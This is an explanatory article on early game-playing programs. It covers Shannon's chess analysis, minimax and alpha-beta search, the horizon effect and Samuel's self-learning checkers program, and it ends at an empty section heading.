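# Game-playing AI from search to planning: checkers, chess, bridge and real-time strategy games

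## What does a computer have to do to play a game?

Game-playing artificial intelligence is the part of computer science that builds programs to choose moves in games such as checkers, chess and bridge. Work on it began in the 1940s, before any computer could run such a program, and games remained one of the main testing grounds for artificial intelligence for the rest of the century. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. A program can search, which means trying out possible moves and comparing where they lead. It can also plan, which means choosing larger steps before working out the individual moves. Researchers have long disagreed about how much of each a program needs and how much of its knowledge people should write by hand.

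Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, made the case for starting with chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He thought a chess program might have no practical importance in itself, but he wanted one because the same methods might later be useful in machines that translate languages, route telephone calls or make decisions in simplified military operations. Chess has exact rules and an exact goal, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and its separate squares and pieces suit a digital machine. People also generally believe that playing chess well takes thought, so a program that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking.

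### The game tree

To choose a move, a program needs a way to represent what could happen next. The usual one is a game tree, which has the present position at its root. Each legal move branches to a new position, each reply branches from there, and so on until the game ends. A ply is one move by one player. Chess players count a turn by White and a turn by Black as one move, so a 40-move game is 80 plies long. The branching factor is the average number of legal moves in a position.

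Chess is a game of perfect information, meaning that each player can see the whole position and knows every move so far. It also involves no chance. Shannon pointed out that, because of these two facts, in any position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. A program could find out which by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. Shannon joked that two players with unlimited intellect would sit down and look at the pieces, and then one would resign or they would agree a draw.

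The chess tree is far too big to search completely. Shannon took 30 legal moves as typical, using counts from master games. One move by each side then gives 30 × 30, or roughly 10³, possibilities, and 40 such moves give (10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ possible games. At one game per microsecond, he wrote, a machine would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (The division comes out nearer 10¹⁰⁶.) Hsu (2025), in *Computer Chess Programming as told by C.E. Shannon in the year 1950*, estimated that today's processors, up to 100,000 of them together, are about 10⁸ times faster than Shannon's imagined machine, which lowers the exponent by only eight. Shannon also ruled out a table listing the right move for every position, because he estimated that it would need about 10⁴³ entries.

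### Scoring positions and looking ahead

Some games don't require a deep search of the game tree. In Nim, two players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player about to move is in a losing position. A formula that scores a position without looking further ahead is called an evaluation function. Because Nim's evaluation function is exact, a Nim program has to look only one ply ahead.

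Nobody has an exact formula of this kind for chess. Shannon offered a rough one as an illustration. For each feature in the table below, it subtracts Black's count from White's and multiplies the difference by a weight, and the score is the total:

| Feature counted | Weight |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) | −0.5 |
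| Legal move available | 0.1 |

The score of a position P is f(P) = Σ w(n − n′), where w is the weight of a feature and n and n′ are White's and Black's counts of it. Shannon allowed for further terms. A White rook against a Black bishop is worth 5 − 3 = +2. If White also has one more isolated pawn than Black and five more legal moves, the −0.5 and the +0.5 cancel and the score stays at +2. The king's weight of 200 outweighs everything else so that the formula covers checkmate. Shannon described the weights 0.5 and 0.1 as his own rough estimates, and he warned that chess principles have only "a kind of statistical validity" because almost any of them has a counterexample.

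The formula is also badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. When White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, it puts White nine points ahead, a lead that lasts one ply. Shannon proposed looking ahead until the captures were over, as chess players do, and applying the formula only then.

Minimax is the rule for combining lookahead with evaluation. The program scores the positions at the far end of its search and works back towards the root, assuming that White always takes the branch with the highest score and Black the branch with the lowest. Suppose that White has three moves, that Black has three replies to each, and that the evaluation function gives the nine resulting positions these scores:

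| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +2 | +1 |
| B | +9, −7, 0 | −7 |
| C | +3, +5, −6 | −6 |

White should play A, which yields at least +1 whatever Black does. Move B can win a queen only if Black blunders, and Black's best reply leaves White seven points down. Shannon's diagram has the same shape and the same three results. In symbols, White picks the move i that maximises the minimum of f(Pᵢⱼ) over Black's replies j, where Pᵢⱼ is the position after both moves. Looking two moves ahead for each side turns the formula into max min max min f, with the terms in the order the players choose. A method called alpha-beta can reach the same answer without visiting every branch.

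### Shannon's type A and type B

Shannon used the name type A for a chess program that follows every legal move to a fixed depth, an approach later called full-width search. He expected such a program to be slow and weak. Searching three moves ahead for each side means examining about 10⁹ positions. Even at one microsecond per position, which he considered very optimistic, the machine would take more than 16 minutes per move and ten hours for its half of a 40-move game. It would play weakly because it would search only three moves ahead and stop there even with a king in check.

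Strong players examine far fewer positions. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move, and Shannon reproduced one of his records. The master examined sixteen lines of play, from one to nine plies long, and 44 positions in all.

Shannon's type B, or selective, search borrows two habits from such players. It follows each line until the position is reasonably quiet, with no piece hanging and no check pending, but always for at least two moves and never for more than about ten. Before exploring a move M in position P, it also scores the move with a function h(P, M), which gives high scores to checks, captures and attacks and low scores to moves with no obvious point. The minimum score required rises with depth, so the search explores fewer moves from each position as it goes deeper.

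Considering fewer moves in each position saves a lot of computation, because the number of lines is multiplied by the branching factor at every ply. Thirty moves at each of four plies make 810,000 lines. Bernstein's early selective program tried only seven moves at each of four plies, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy*, for a total of 2,401 lines.

A selective program then depends on h, which has to reject moves before the program has searched them. Shannon saw that h could reject good moves. A move that leaves a piece where the opponent can take it looks like a blunder, but it is often very strong because taking the piece loses. A full-width program will find such a move if it searches deep enough to see why the capture loses, but a selective program that has already discarded the move cannot. Shannon had no running program to measure how often this would happen,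 so he based his preference for type B on arithmetic and the example of human masters.

He went further at the end of the paper, sketching a program that would recognise standard situations and call up the moves that usually suit them. For instance, if a knight could not move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it, the program would attack the knight again. He was inclined to think this approach much more efficient, but it required "a rather formidable analysis of the game", because a person can learn from one or two examples while a computer needs every exception spelled out. He thought computers should calculate more than people do, with a little selection, rather than copy human players, because they calculate fast but are poor at recognition.

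### Turing's paper program

The British mathematician Alan Turing had been thinking about mechanical chess since 1941. In 1948 he and the economist David Champernowne devised a set of rules they called Turochamp. Turing's essay "Chess" (1953), reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004), describes a program in enough detail for a person to carry it out. The program tries every move for White and every reply for Black, then follows only checkmates and certain kinds of capture until it reaches a position with none left, which Turing called "dead". In Shannon's terms, the program is type A for the first two plies and type B after that.

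Turing compared the two sides' material by division instead of subtraction. A player with 20 points against 18 has a ratio of 1.11. If the players trade queens, which Turing valued at 10 points each, the ratio rises to 1.25, so this method favors trading pieces when the program is ahead. When several moves tie on material, the program chooses between them using a second score, which includes the square root of the number of moves open to each piece.

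No computer of the time ran these rules. Turing worked through them with pencil and paper and lost in 29 moves to a colleague, Alick Glennie. Each move took him more than half an hour, according to *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017), which calls the program Turochamp. *Turing, Kasparov and the future* (Haworth, 2013) identifies it as a separate design, later than Turochamp. This is probably right, because Turing printed the game directly beneath the rules in his essay, and those rules differ from the ones Champernowne remembered.

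In 2004 the software company ChessBase coded Turing's rules, and the program's moves differed from his in ten places, starting with the first move. Turing advanced his king's pawn two squares. Under the rules, advancing it one square scores 0.2 less for pawn advancement but 0.4 more for king safety, which is measured by counting the squares a queen could reach from the king's square. As a chess player Turing knew that king safety hardly matters on move one, and Friedel and Kasparov report that the ChessBase programmer thought he never did the calculation. Turing called the program "a caricature of my own play". It overlooked the same things he did, and he attributed this to a poor choice of which moves to follow up, a weakness that Shannon's h can also have.

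### Search and planning

Shannon's two strategies and most of Turing's rules are forms of search, since they try moves one at a time and compare the results. A person travelling from a house in Leeds to an office in Paris could also search, by considering every turning at the first street corner, then every turning after that. In practice the traveller first decides to get to the station, take a train to London, take another to Paris and finish on foot, and then works out how to reach the station. Planning means choosing among a few larger steps like these, each with a purpose, and then working out the moves inside each one. A planner still compares alternatives, such as flights and trains, but there are far fewer of them because each is a whole step rather than a single turning.

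In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field submitted in 1960, Marvin Minsky estimated how much intermediate goals can reduce a search. If a problem has ten choices at each of 20 steps, a blind search involves 10²⁰ trials. Four evenly spaced intermediate goals divide the problem into five searches of four steps each. The trials for these searches add instead of multiplying, so the total falls to 5 × 10⁴. Good goals may be hard to find, but even if a program tried a million useless sets first, it would still need two billion times fewer trials than the blind search.

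Minsky's calculation leaves out the opponent, who chooses every second move and tries to spoil the first player's plans. A ten-move plan may be worthless after one reply, so a planning program needs steps that the other side cannot easily prevent, or a stock of alternatives. People also have to supply the larger steps, as they did for the hierarchical task network (HTN) planner that won the computer bridge championship in 1997. That planner used stored methods to break tasks into smaller ones. *Game-playing Programs* (2002), an article in an encyclopedia of cognitive science, judged that planning in games had not performed as well as search, but most of its evidence came from board games, and other kinds of game are hard for different reasons.

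### What makes a game hard

Five properties matter most, and games combine them differently. Bridge is a card game for two partnerships. In a real-time strategy (RTS) game, such as *StarCraft*, all players gather resources, build and fight at once, without taking turns.

| | Size | Hidden information | Chance | Simultaneous action | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Large: about 10⁴⁰ | None | None | None | Minutes per move |
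| Chess | Very large: about 10¹²⁰ | None | None | None | Minutes per move |
| Bridge | Modest for one known deal, but there are millions of possible deals | Other players' cards | The deal | None | Minutes per hand |
| RTS games | Enormous: many units, each with many possible actions | Usually, the enemy's distant units | Usually minor | Constant | Fractions of a second |

Minsky estimated the two board-game sizes for a search of the whole game. The size of a search depends on the length of the game as well as its branching factor. *Game-playing Programs* gives a branching factor of 35 for chess and 250 for Go, where a typical game lasts more than 300 moves.

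Hidden information, also called imperfect information, causes a different problem because the program does not know which position it is in. In bridge, one player, the declarer, plays both their own hand and their partner's, which lies face up, so the declarer sees 26 cards. The other 26 can be divided between the two opponents in 10,400,600 ways. (*Game-playing Programs* gives more than 20 million, about double the true figure.) A program that treated each of these as a separate position would need a tree for every one, and it would still have to choose a single card that made sense across all of them.

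Chance adds branches that neither player controls. Dice raise backgammon's branching factor to about 400, and a program has to weigh outcomes by their probability instead of assuming the worst. In bridge, the only chance event is the deal, which happens before play begins.

Minimax relies on the players choosing in a fixed order, so it does not work as it stands when both sides act at once and neither can see the other's choice before making its own. Time pressure makes this worse, because the enemy's army in an RTS game keeps moving while the program thinks, whereas a chess position stays the same while the clock runs. If a program spends ten seconds finding the perfect decision, the situation it analyzed has already changed.

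## How can a program skip most of the game tree?

Alpha-beta lets a minimax program skip the many branches that cannot change the result, whatever scores they contain. Unlike Shannon's type B search, which can discard a good move, alpha-beta always gives the same value as a full minimax search to the same depth.

### Two searches by hand

In the earlier minimax example, White chose between moves A, B and C, and Black had three replies to each. The program starts with A, finds scores of +4, +1 and +2, and values the move at +1. It turns to B, where the first reply scores +9 and the second −7. It can now abandon B without scoring the third reply. Black would choose that reply only if it scored lower than −7, which would make B even worse for White, and A already gives White +1.

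The program can't skip any replies to move C, because the one that rules it out (−6) comes last. It therefore scores eight of the nine positions. If Black's best reply to each move had come first, the program would have rejected B after seeing −7 and C after seeing −6, and would have scored only five positions. If it had tried White's moves in the order B, C, A, it would have scored all nine.

In a deeper tree, the program passes two numbers down each line of play. Alpha is the highest score White can force through the alternatives found so far, and beta is the lowest score Black can hold White to. The program stops searching a position with Black to move once its value falls to alpha or below, because White will avoid it, and a position with White to move once its value reaches beta or more, because Black will avoid it.

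Hart and Edwards (1961), in *The Tree Prune (TP) Algorithm*, an MIT memo, worked through a three-ply tree with 27 end positions. White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and White then has three moves again:

| White's first move | Black's reply | White's best score after it | End positions skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | b | At least 9 | 2 |
| 1 | c | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | a | 5 | 0 |
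| 2 | b | At least 9 | 1 |
| 2 | c | At least 6 | 2 |
| 3 | a | No more than 5 | 0 |
| 3 | b and c | Not needed | 6 |

After move 1, reply a holds White to 8. The first position the program scores under reply b is worth 9, so Black will prefer a, and the program skips the other two positions under b. Reply c holds White to 4, which is the value of move 1. Move 2 is worth 5, and the cutoffs under its replies b and c work the same way. Under move 3, the first reply holds White to 5 or less. Move 2 already guarantees White 5, so the program skips Black's other two replies and the six positions below them. In total, it scores 16 of the 27 end positions.

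The alternative that causes a cutoff can lie many plies higher in the tree. In an example from Plaat's *Research & Re-search* (1996), White can already force a score of 12. If the program reaches a position further down where Black can hold White to 10, it can stop searching that position.

### The best case

Suppose that every position has b legal moves and that the program searches d plies deep. Minimax scores bᵈ end positions. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta scores only

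b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where ⌈d/2⌉ is half the depth rounded up and ⌊d/2⌋ is half the depth rounded down.

The formula comes from the two things the program has to prove. To prove that White can get at least a certain score, it must examine one good move for White in each position but all of Black's replies. Only Black's plies branch, so this takes b^⌊d/2⌋ end positions. To prove that Black can hold White to that score, it must examine one good reply for Black but all of White's moves, which takes b^⌈d/2⌉. The formula subtracts one because the end position reached by best play on both sides is counted twice.

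With 30 moves per position and six plies, minimax scores 30⁶ = 729,000,000 end positions. In the best case, alpha-beta scores 27,000 + 27,000 − 1 = 53,999. At Shannon's rate of one microsecond per position, this cuts the time from twelve minutes to about a twentieth of a second. A program could also use the time saved to search deeper. In the best case, alpha-beta would score about 753 million positions at eleven plies, slightly more than minimax scores at six.

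Tournament chess allows two hours for 40 moves. Plaat calculated that a program scoring a million positions a second would have time for about 180 million per move. With 35 legal moves in each position, minimax would search five plies and part of a sixth. By the formula, alpha-beta with perfect move ordering would finish ten. The work still grows exponentially, by a factor of about 35 for every two further plies.

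Hart and Edwards credited the formula to a colleague, Mike Levin, and referred readers to him for an informal proof. Their revised memo, *The α-β Heuristic* (1963), illustrated it with a perfectly ordered tree in which the program had to evaluate only 17 of the 81 end positions. In 1975 Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved that no method can find the minimax value of such a tree by evaluating fewer.

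Several people had found alpha-beta by then, though some gave it little attention. John McCarthy thought of it in 1956 at the Dartmouth summer project on artificial intelligence, when Bernstein presented plans for his selective chess program. McCarthy told him that the program ought to prune in this way, but Bernstein disagreed. McCarthy's own version also used optimistic and pessimistic estimates of each position. Edwards and Hart worked out that without these estimates the method always gives the same result as minimax, which McCarthy had not realised. Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon had published a partial version in 1958, and Alexander Brudno published the full method in Russian in 1963. Arthur Samuel later said that his checkers programs of the late 1950s had used it too. According to Plaat, Samuel had not mentioned it because he thought other parts of his work mattered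 more.

### Trying the best move first

Alpha-beta skips the most positions when the program tries the best move first, but the program doesn't know which move is best before it searches. With the worst ordering, alpha-beta skips nothing. Programs therefore need quick ways to guess which move to try first. A wrong guess slows the search but does not change the answer.

One simple rule is to try captures first, starting with the most valuable piece that can be taken, because a capture often refutes a bad move. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) describes another rule, the killer heuristic. A move that has just caused a cutoff in one position may well cause one in a neighbouring position. For example, if White threatens checkmate and Black makes an irrelevant move on the far side of the board, the same checkmate refutes most other irrelevant moves. A typical program keeps the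 two most successful killers for each ply and tries them early wherever they are legal. The history heuristic, which Jonathan Schaeffer introduced in 1983, counts how often each move has succeeded anywhere in the tree.

Iterative deepening uses shallower searches to guess the best moves. The program searches one ply deep, then starts again and searches two, then three, and so on, each time beginning with the best line from the previous search. Each new ply multiplies the work several times over, so the earlier searches add little to the total. Marsland measured an average overhead of only 5% even when the program stored nothing except the order of its first moves. With a table of best moves from the previous search, the repeated searches often took less time in total than a single search to the full depth. Iterative deepening also ensures that the program has a move ready when its time runs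 out.

The usual place to keep those best moves is a transposition table, a store of positions the program has already analysed. Chess players can often reach the same position by making the same moves in a different order, or "transposing". A plain tree search would analyse the position again each time. Ginsberg (2001), in *GIB*, traces the table to the chess program that Richard Greenblatt and two colleagues described in 1967. (Ginsberg's bridge program later stored whole sets of similar positions in each entry.)

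Each entry holds the position's score, the best move found, the depth of the search that produced the score, and whether the score is exact or only an upper or lower bound. The depth matters because a score from a two-ply search can't replace one from a six-ply search. Even when the stored search is too shallow, its best move is a good one to try first.

The program needs to find the right entry quickly. Marsland recommends a method that Albert Zobrist proposed in 1970. The program assigns a random number to each combination of piece and square, 12 × 64 = 768 numbers in all. It combines the numbers for the pieces on the board using exclusive-or, an operation in which applying the same number twice cancels it out. To move a knight, the program applies the knight's number for the old square, which removes it, and then its number for the new square. It uses the result to work out where in the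 table to look.

In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) measured how well these methods worked in the tournament programs Phoenix (chess), Chinook (checkers) and Keyano (Othello), averaging the results over 20 test positions. When a cutoff occurred in a position the program had searched deeply, the first move tried had caused it over 90–95% of the time. Close to the end of the search, where the table could not help, the figure fell to about 90% for chess and checkers and 75% for Othello.

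The table also saved work directly by letting the program recognise transpositions. This shrank the best-case tree by a factor of four in chess at nine plies and a factor of nine in checkers at fifteen. The reduction was smaller in Othello because each move can change many squares, so playing the same moves in a different order is less likely to produce the same position.

Earlier researchers had reported that the chess programs Belle, Hitech and Zugzwang searched between 1.2 and 2.2 times as many positions as the best case. Plaat and colleagues warned that such figures look better at odd depths. Even with perfect move ordering, a program would have to search most of the positions that an odd ply adds, so ordering mistakes affect the ratio less. The tree can also be smaller than this best case, because alpha-beta stops at the first move it finds that causes a cutoff, even if another would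 need much less search. For instance, a run of checks can need less search because it leaves the opponent few replies. Plaat's thesis estimated that choosing the cutoffs that need the least search and making more use of transpositions could shrink the tree by a further factor of at least 1.25 in chess and 2 in checkers.

### Asking only whether a move is better

Once a program has a good first move, it only has to test whether any other move is better, which takes less searching than finding each move's exact score. A zero-window search does this by setting alpha and beta next to each other, with no possible score between them, so every result is either "no better" or "better".

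Marsland gives a small example with eight end positions. The first move considered for White is worth 5. After the second, Black's first reply lets White choose between positions worth 9 and 7. Ordinary alpha-beta scores both, because the exact value might matter later. A zero-window search tests only whether White can get at least 6, so it skips the 7 after finding the 9. Black's other reply holds White to 3, so White keeps the first move. In total, alpha-beta scores seven of the eight positions and the zero-window search scores six.

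If a move turns out to be better, the program usually has to search it again with a wider window to find its value. These repeat searches are rare when the moves are well ordered, and the transposition table makes them faster. Marsland found that a program combining zero-window search with iterative deepening and stored moves came close to the best case at odd depths.

### The horizon effect

All of these methods reproduce the minimax value, including any errors in it. A search that stops at a fixed depth ignores everything beyond that depth, which is called its horizon. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named the resulting error the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). It occurs when a program makes a bad move because the move pushes an unavoidable loss just beyond the horizon.

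Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, gives the example of a White bishop on the square a4, which Black's pawns are about to trap. If it retreats to b3, Black plays a pawn to c4 and wins it next move. Suppose that the program searches three plies and then follows only captures:

1. It tries the retreat. Black's pawn advances, White makes some other move, and the captures that follow show the bishop lost.
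2. It then tries pushing a pawn to e5, attacking a knight. Black's best reply is to take the pawn.
3. White now retreats the bishop to b3, and the three plies are over. Black's pawn advance is not a capture, so the program does not consider it.

Using Shannon's weights, the program now calculates that it will lose a pawn, worth 1, instead of a bishop, worth 3, so it gives up the pawn. On the next turn the bishop is still in danger, so the program gives up a rook for a bishop, a net loss of 2, to delay the loss again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

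Searching deeper moves the horizon but does not remove it. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) shows a position that Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Many programs of the early 1980s instead pushed four pawns, one after another, into the path of the attacking bishop. The bishop took all four, and the game was a draw.

The same fault can make a program take a gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn close to promotion. Advancing it at once forces Black to give up a knight for it, but White must then checkmate with only a bishop and knight, which is difficult. If White made two bishop moves first, the pawn would be certain to become a queen. A three-ply search is deep enough to find the win of the knight but not the promotion, so the program advances the pawn at once.

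One remedy is quiescence search, which continues past the normal depth until the position is quiet. Shannon and Turing both proposed versions of it. In a common form, the side to move can either accept the evaluation function's score or try a capture, and the program keeps whichever result is better for that side. This deals with half-finished exchanges, but as the trapped bishop shows, a search limited to captures misses quiet threats. Programs can also search checks and pawn promotions, but this makes the search larger. Marsland noted that there was no theory of which moves to include.

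The other remedy is to extend the main search along lines that seem to need it. Greenblatt's program searched two plies further whenever it found a new best line, to see whether the advantage lasted. In the bishop example, those two plies would include Black's pawn advance and expose the trick. Berliner pointed out that this search would still miss a threat needing two or more moves. Many programs also add a ply for every check in a line, which takes fairly little computation because a player in check has few legal moves. Deep Blue later used a more elaborate set of extensions. In 1986 Marsland still listed the horizon effect as an unresolved defect that every chess program showed to some degree.

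## What did Samuel's checkers program learn?

Alpha-beta makes a search faster, but the quality of the chosen move still depends on how well the evaluation function scores the positions where the search stops. Shannon roughly guessed the weights in his function. Arthur Samuel, who began writing a checkers program at IBM in the early 1950s, wanted the computer to work out the weights itself.

Checkers, or draughts, uses 32 squares of an 8 × 8 board. Each player starts with 12 men, which move one square diagonally forward. A man that reaches the far row becomes a king and can also move backwards. A piece captures by jumping over a neighbouring enemy piece into the empty square beyond, and it can make several jumps in one move. A player who cannot move loses.

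In checkers, a player who can jump an opposing piece must do so. This leaves few legal moves in the middle of an exchange, so exchanges take little computation to search. Samuel estimated that forced jumps cut the branching factor from about eight to six. The rule also lets a player sacrifice a piece to force an opposing piece out of position, which checkers players call a pitch.

### Aims and machines

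Samuel explained in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that he preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. Programmers had to spell out every method in detail, and he thought computers that learned from experience could eventually save them much of that work. He considered training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment but judged that practical devices were a long way off, so he designed a program to learn particular things about one game. He refused to give it standard openings or other advice on how to play.

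Samuel's first working program ran on an IBM 701 in 1952. He rewrote it for the larger IBM 704, had a learning version by 1955 and showed it on television on February 24, 1956. IBM's president, Thomas Watson, arranged a demonstration for shareholders and predicted that the stock would rise fifteen points, which it did.

The 1959 program normally searched at least three plies ahead and continued while captures were pending, up to 20 plies. It took about 30 seconds per move. Like Shannon's chess formula, its evaluation function was a weighted sum of features, which Samuel called a polynomial. A king counted for one and a half men.

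### Remembering positions

Samuel's simplest method was rote learning. The program saved each position it met in play, together with the minimax score from its search. Suppose it saved a position after a three-ply search. If a three-ply search in a later game ended at the same position, the program could use the stored score instead of the evaluation function, effectively searching that line six plies deep. It could then save the new score and build on it in another game. Samuel's paper describes the program as storing these search scores, whereas IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* describes it as recording whether each position led to a win or a loss.

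The early versions had trouble finishing games. With two kings against one, nearly every move keeps the win, so a program that has stored all these positions as wins has no basis for choosing a move that makes progress. Samuel fixed this by shrinking each score slightly for every ply it passed back through the tree, so that the program preferred quicker wins and slower losses.

The program also had to discard some stored positions, because its magnetic tape could not hold them all. Each position had an age, which the program increased at regular intervals and halved whenever it used the position. It deleted positions that grew too old.

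The tape eventually held about 53,000 positions from games the program had played against itself and against people, and from games replayed from books. The program played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves ahead, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a "rather better-than-average novice". He estimated that the middle game would need at least 20 times as many positions, because the same position was so unlikely to come up twice.

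### Adjusting the weights

To use its experience in positions it had never seen, the program had to learn something more general than the scores of individual positions. Samuel had it adjust the weights in its polynomial. The program had no outside measure of how good a position was, so it used its own search. A score based on looking several plies ahead is usually more reliable than an immediate one, and the program changed its weights to bring the immediate score closer to the score from the search.

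The program saved the score of each position it faced. After it had moved and the opponent had replied, it searched from the new position to get a new score, then subtracted the old score from it. Samuel called the difference delta. If delta was positive, the old score had probably been too low, so the features that had raised it should get more weight and those that had lowered it should get less.

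The program made these changes through a running record for each feature, between −1 and +1, of how often the feature's sign had matched delta's. The feature with the strongest record received the maximum weight, and the others received smaller powers of 2 according to their records. Here is one update with two features and invented numbers:

| | Mobility | Centre control |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the old position | +2 | −2 |
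| Old record | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Old weight | 4 | 8 |
| New record | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| New weight | 8 | 4 |

The old score is 2 × 4 − 2 × 8 = −8. The later search returns +6, so delta is +14. Mobility was positive, like delta, so its record moves one-sixteenth of the way towards +1: 0.24 + (1 − 0.24)/16 ≈ 0.29. Centre control was negative, so its record moves one-sixteenth of the way towards −1, from 0.30 to about 0.22. Mobility now has the stronger record and gets the larger weight. With the new weights, the old position scores 2 × 8 − 2 × 4 = +8, much closer to +6.

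The program could easily have overshot, because its rule depended mainly on the sign of delta. It ignored very small deltas, doubled the change to the records when the balance of pieces had shifted, and quadrupled it when a win or loss was almost certain.

Samuel pointed out that a program grading itself this way might learn to count the squares on the board. That number never changes, so the immediate and later scores would always agree, and the program would learn nothing about checkers. He prevented this by fixing the weight for piece advantage himself instead of letting the program learn it.

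For self-play, Samuel set up two players called Alpha and Beta (unrelated to the two bounds in alpha-beta search). Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta copied its weights. If Alpha failed three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a set of weights that no small change could improve.

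### Choosing the features

The program also chose which features to use. Samuel supplied 38 features besides piece advantage, and 16 were active at a time. After each move, the program gave a mark to the active feature with the weakest record. Once a feature had eight marks, it went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top replaced it.

Twenty-seven of the features were simple, such as the number of squares a side could move to or whether its men guarded the back row. The others each combined two simple features, for example by counting only when a side had both good mobility and control of the centre. There were 1,404 possible combinations, far too many to use at once.

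In the first 28 games of self-play, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them later regained it with the opposite sign. The program played extremely poorly for seven games. Fairly good amateurs then found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people described it as a better-than-average player.

Samuel traced some of the instability to rewarding the wrong positions. A big capture produced a large delta, but the quiet moves that had prepared it deserved the credit. He let the program compare positions further apart when delta was small, and introduced new features a quarter as often. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses before the changes. The results are not strictly comparable, because a programming error stopped Beta from copying Alpha for part of the series.

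This version played a good middle game but opened weakly, while the rote learner did the opposite. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one king in a double corner. Samuel nevertheless concluded that a computer could learn in eight to ten hours to play better than the person who had programmed it.

### Learning from masters

A weighted sum treats each feature separately, but in checkers one feature often matters only when another is present. Samuel's 1967 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, replaced the sum with signature tables, an idea he credited to Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT. A signature table has an entry for every combination of values in a small group of features. For example, five features that can each favour either side or neither have 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

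A single table for all the features would have been impossibly large, so Samuel arranged smaller tables in layers. In one version, nine tables each combined three of the 27 features. Three more tables combined the results from those nine, and a final table combined their results into a score. He used a separate set of tables for each of six phases of the game.

The program filled in the tables by studying master play. Samuel had about 250,000 positions from published games put on tape. In each position, the program compared the move in the book with the other legal moves. If there were eight other moves, the combinations produced by the book move gained eight points in their favour, and those produced by each other move gained one point against. An entry with A points in favour and D against had the value (A − D)/(A + D), so 60 in favour and 20 against gave 0.5.

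Samuel tested the two methods by how highly they ranked the book move without a normal search. A score of +1 means that the program always rated it above every alternative, and −1 that it never rated it above any:

| Book moves studied | Weighted sum | Signature tables |
|---|---|---|
| 5,446 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50,294 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 183,877 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

By the end, the tables ranked about 74% of the alternatives below the book move, while the weighted sum, which had stopped improving after about 50,000 moves, ranked 63% below it. On a separate set of 895 moves, the tables ranked the book move alone in first place 38% of the time. These tests measured agreement with masters, not playing strength, and a position can have more than one good move.

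The program still depended on search. By 1967 it used alpha-beta on an IBM 7094 and discarded moves that looked poor after a short search, as in Shannon's type B strategy. This was risky when a good move involved a pitch (a temporary sacrifice), because the short search often ended before the program won its piece back. Checkers experts thought it examined too many moves, but whenever Samuel pruned harder, it occasionally made conspicuous blunders.

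### One win and many losses

In 1961 the editors of the anthology *Computers and Thought* asked Samuel for the best game his program had played. He arranged a match against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, and the program beat him in 1962. IBM's *Research News* called Nealey a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reprints an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and had never played in the leading tournaments.

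Schaeffer checked the game with his own program, Chinook. The position was drawn until move 16, when Nealey moved the last man guarding his back row and let Samuel's program get a king. An eleven-ply search by Chinook was enough to show that this move lost. On move 25, Samuel's program weakened its own back row and gave Nealey a chance to draw, which he missed. Samuel's notes had called move 25 a masterstroke. Nealey said he had faced no such competition in an endgame since 1954.

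Nealey won a six-game rematch by post the next year, with one win and five draws. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) calls this decisive, but the number of draws suggests that the program could compete with a good regional player. It did worse against the best players. In 1965 it lost four games to the world champion, Walter Hellman, and four to his challenger, Derek Oldbury, and only drew once, with Hellman in a hurried over-the-board game. The program used the weighted sum in the Nealey rematch and against Hellman, so those games provide little evidence about the signature tables.

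In the 1970s Eric Jensen and Tom Truscott at Duke University wrote a stronger program, PAASLOW, using as much human knowledge of checkers as they could. In May 1977 it lost a friendly match to a grandmaster, Elbert Lowder, with one win, two losses and two draws. The same month it played two games by telephone against a 1970 version of Samuel's program. Samuel (1977), in *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match*, reported that time ran out with Duke apparently winning both. Later analysis suggested that one might be a draw, and in the other his program had probably followed a wrongly recorded book move. He thought it was too early to choose between giving a program knowledge and having it learn, but he still expected that a program would need to learn in order to beat everyone.

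### How checkers came to seem finished

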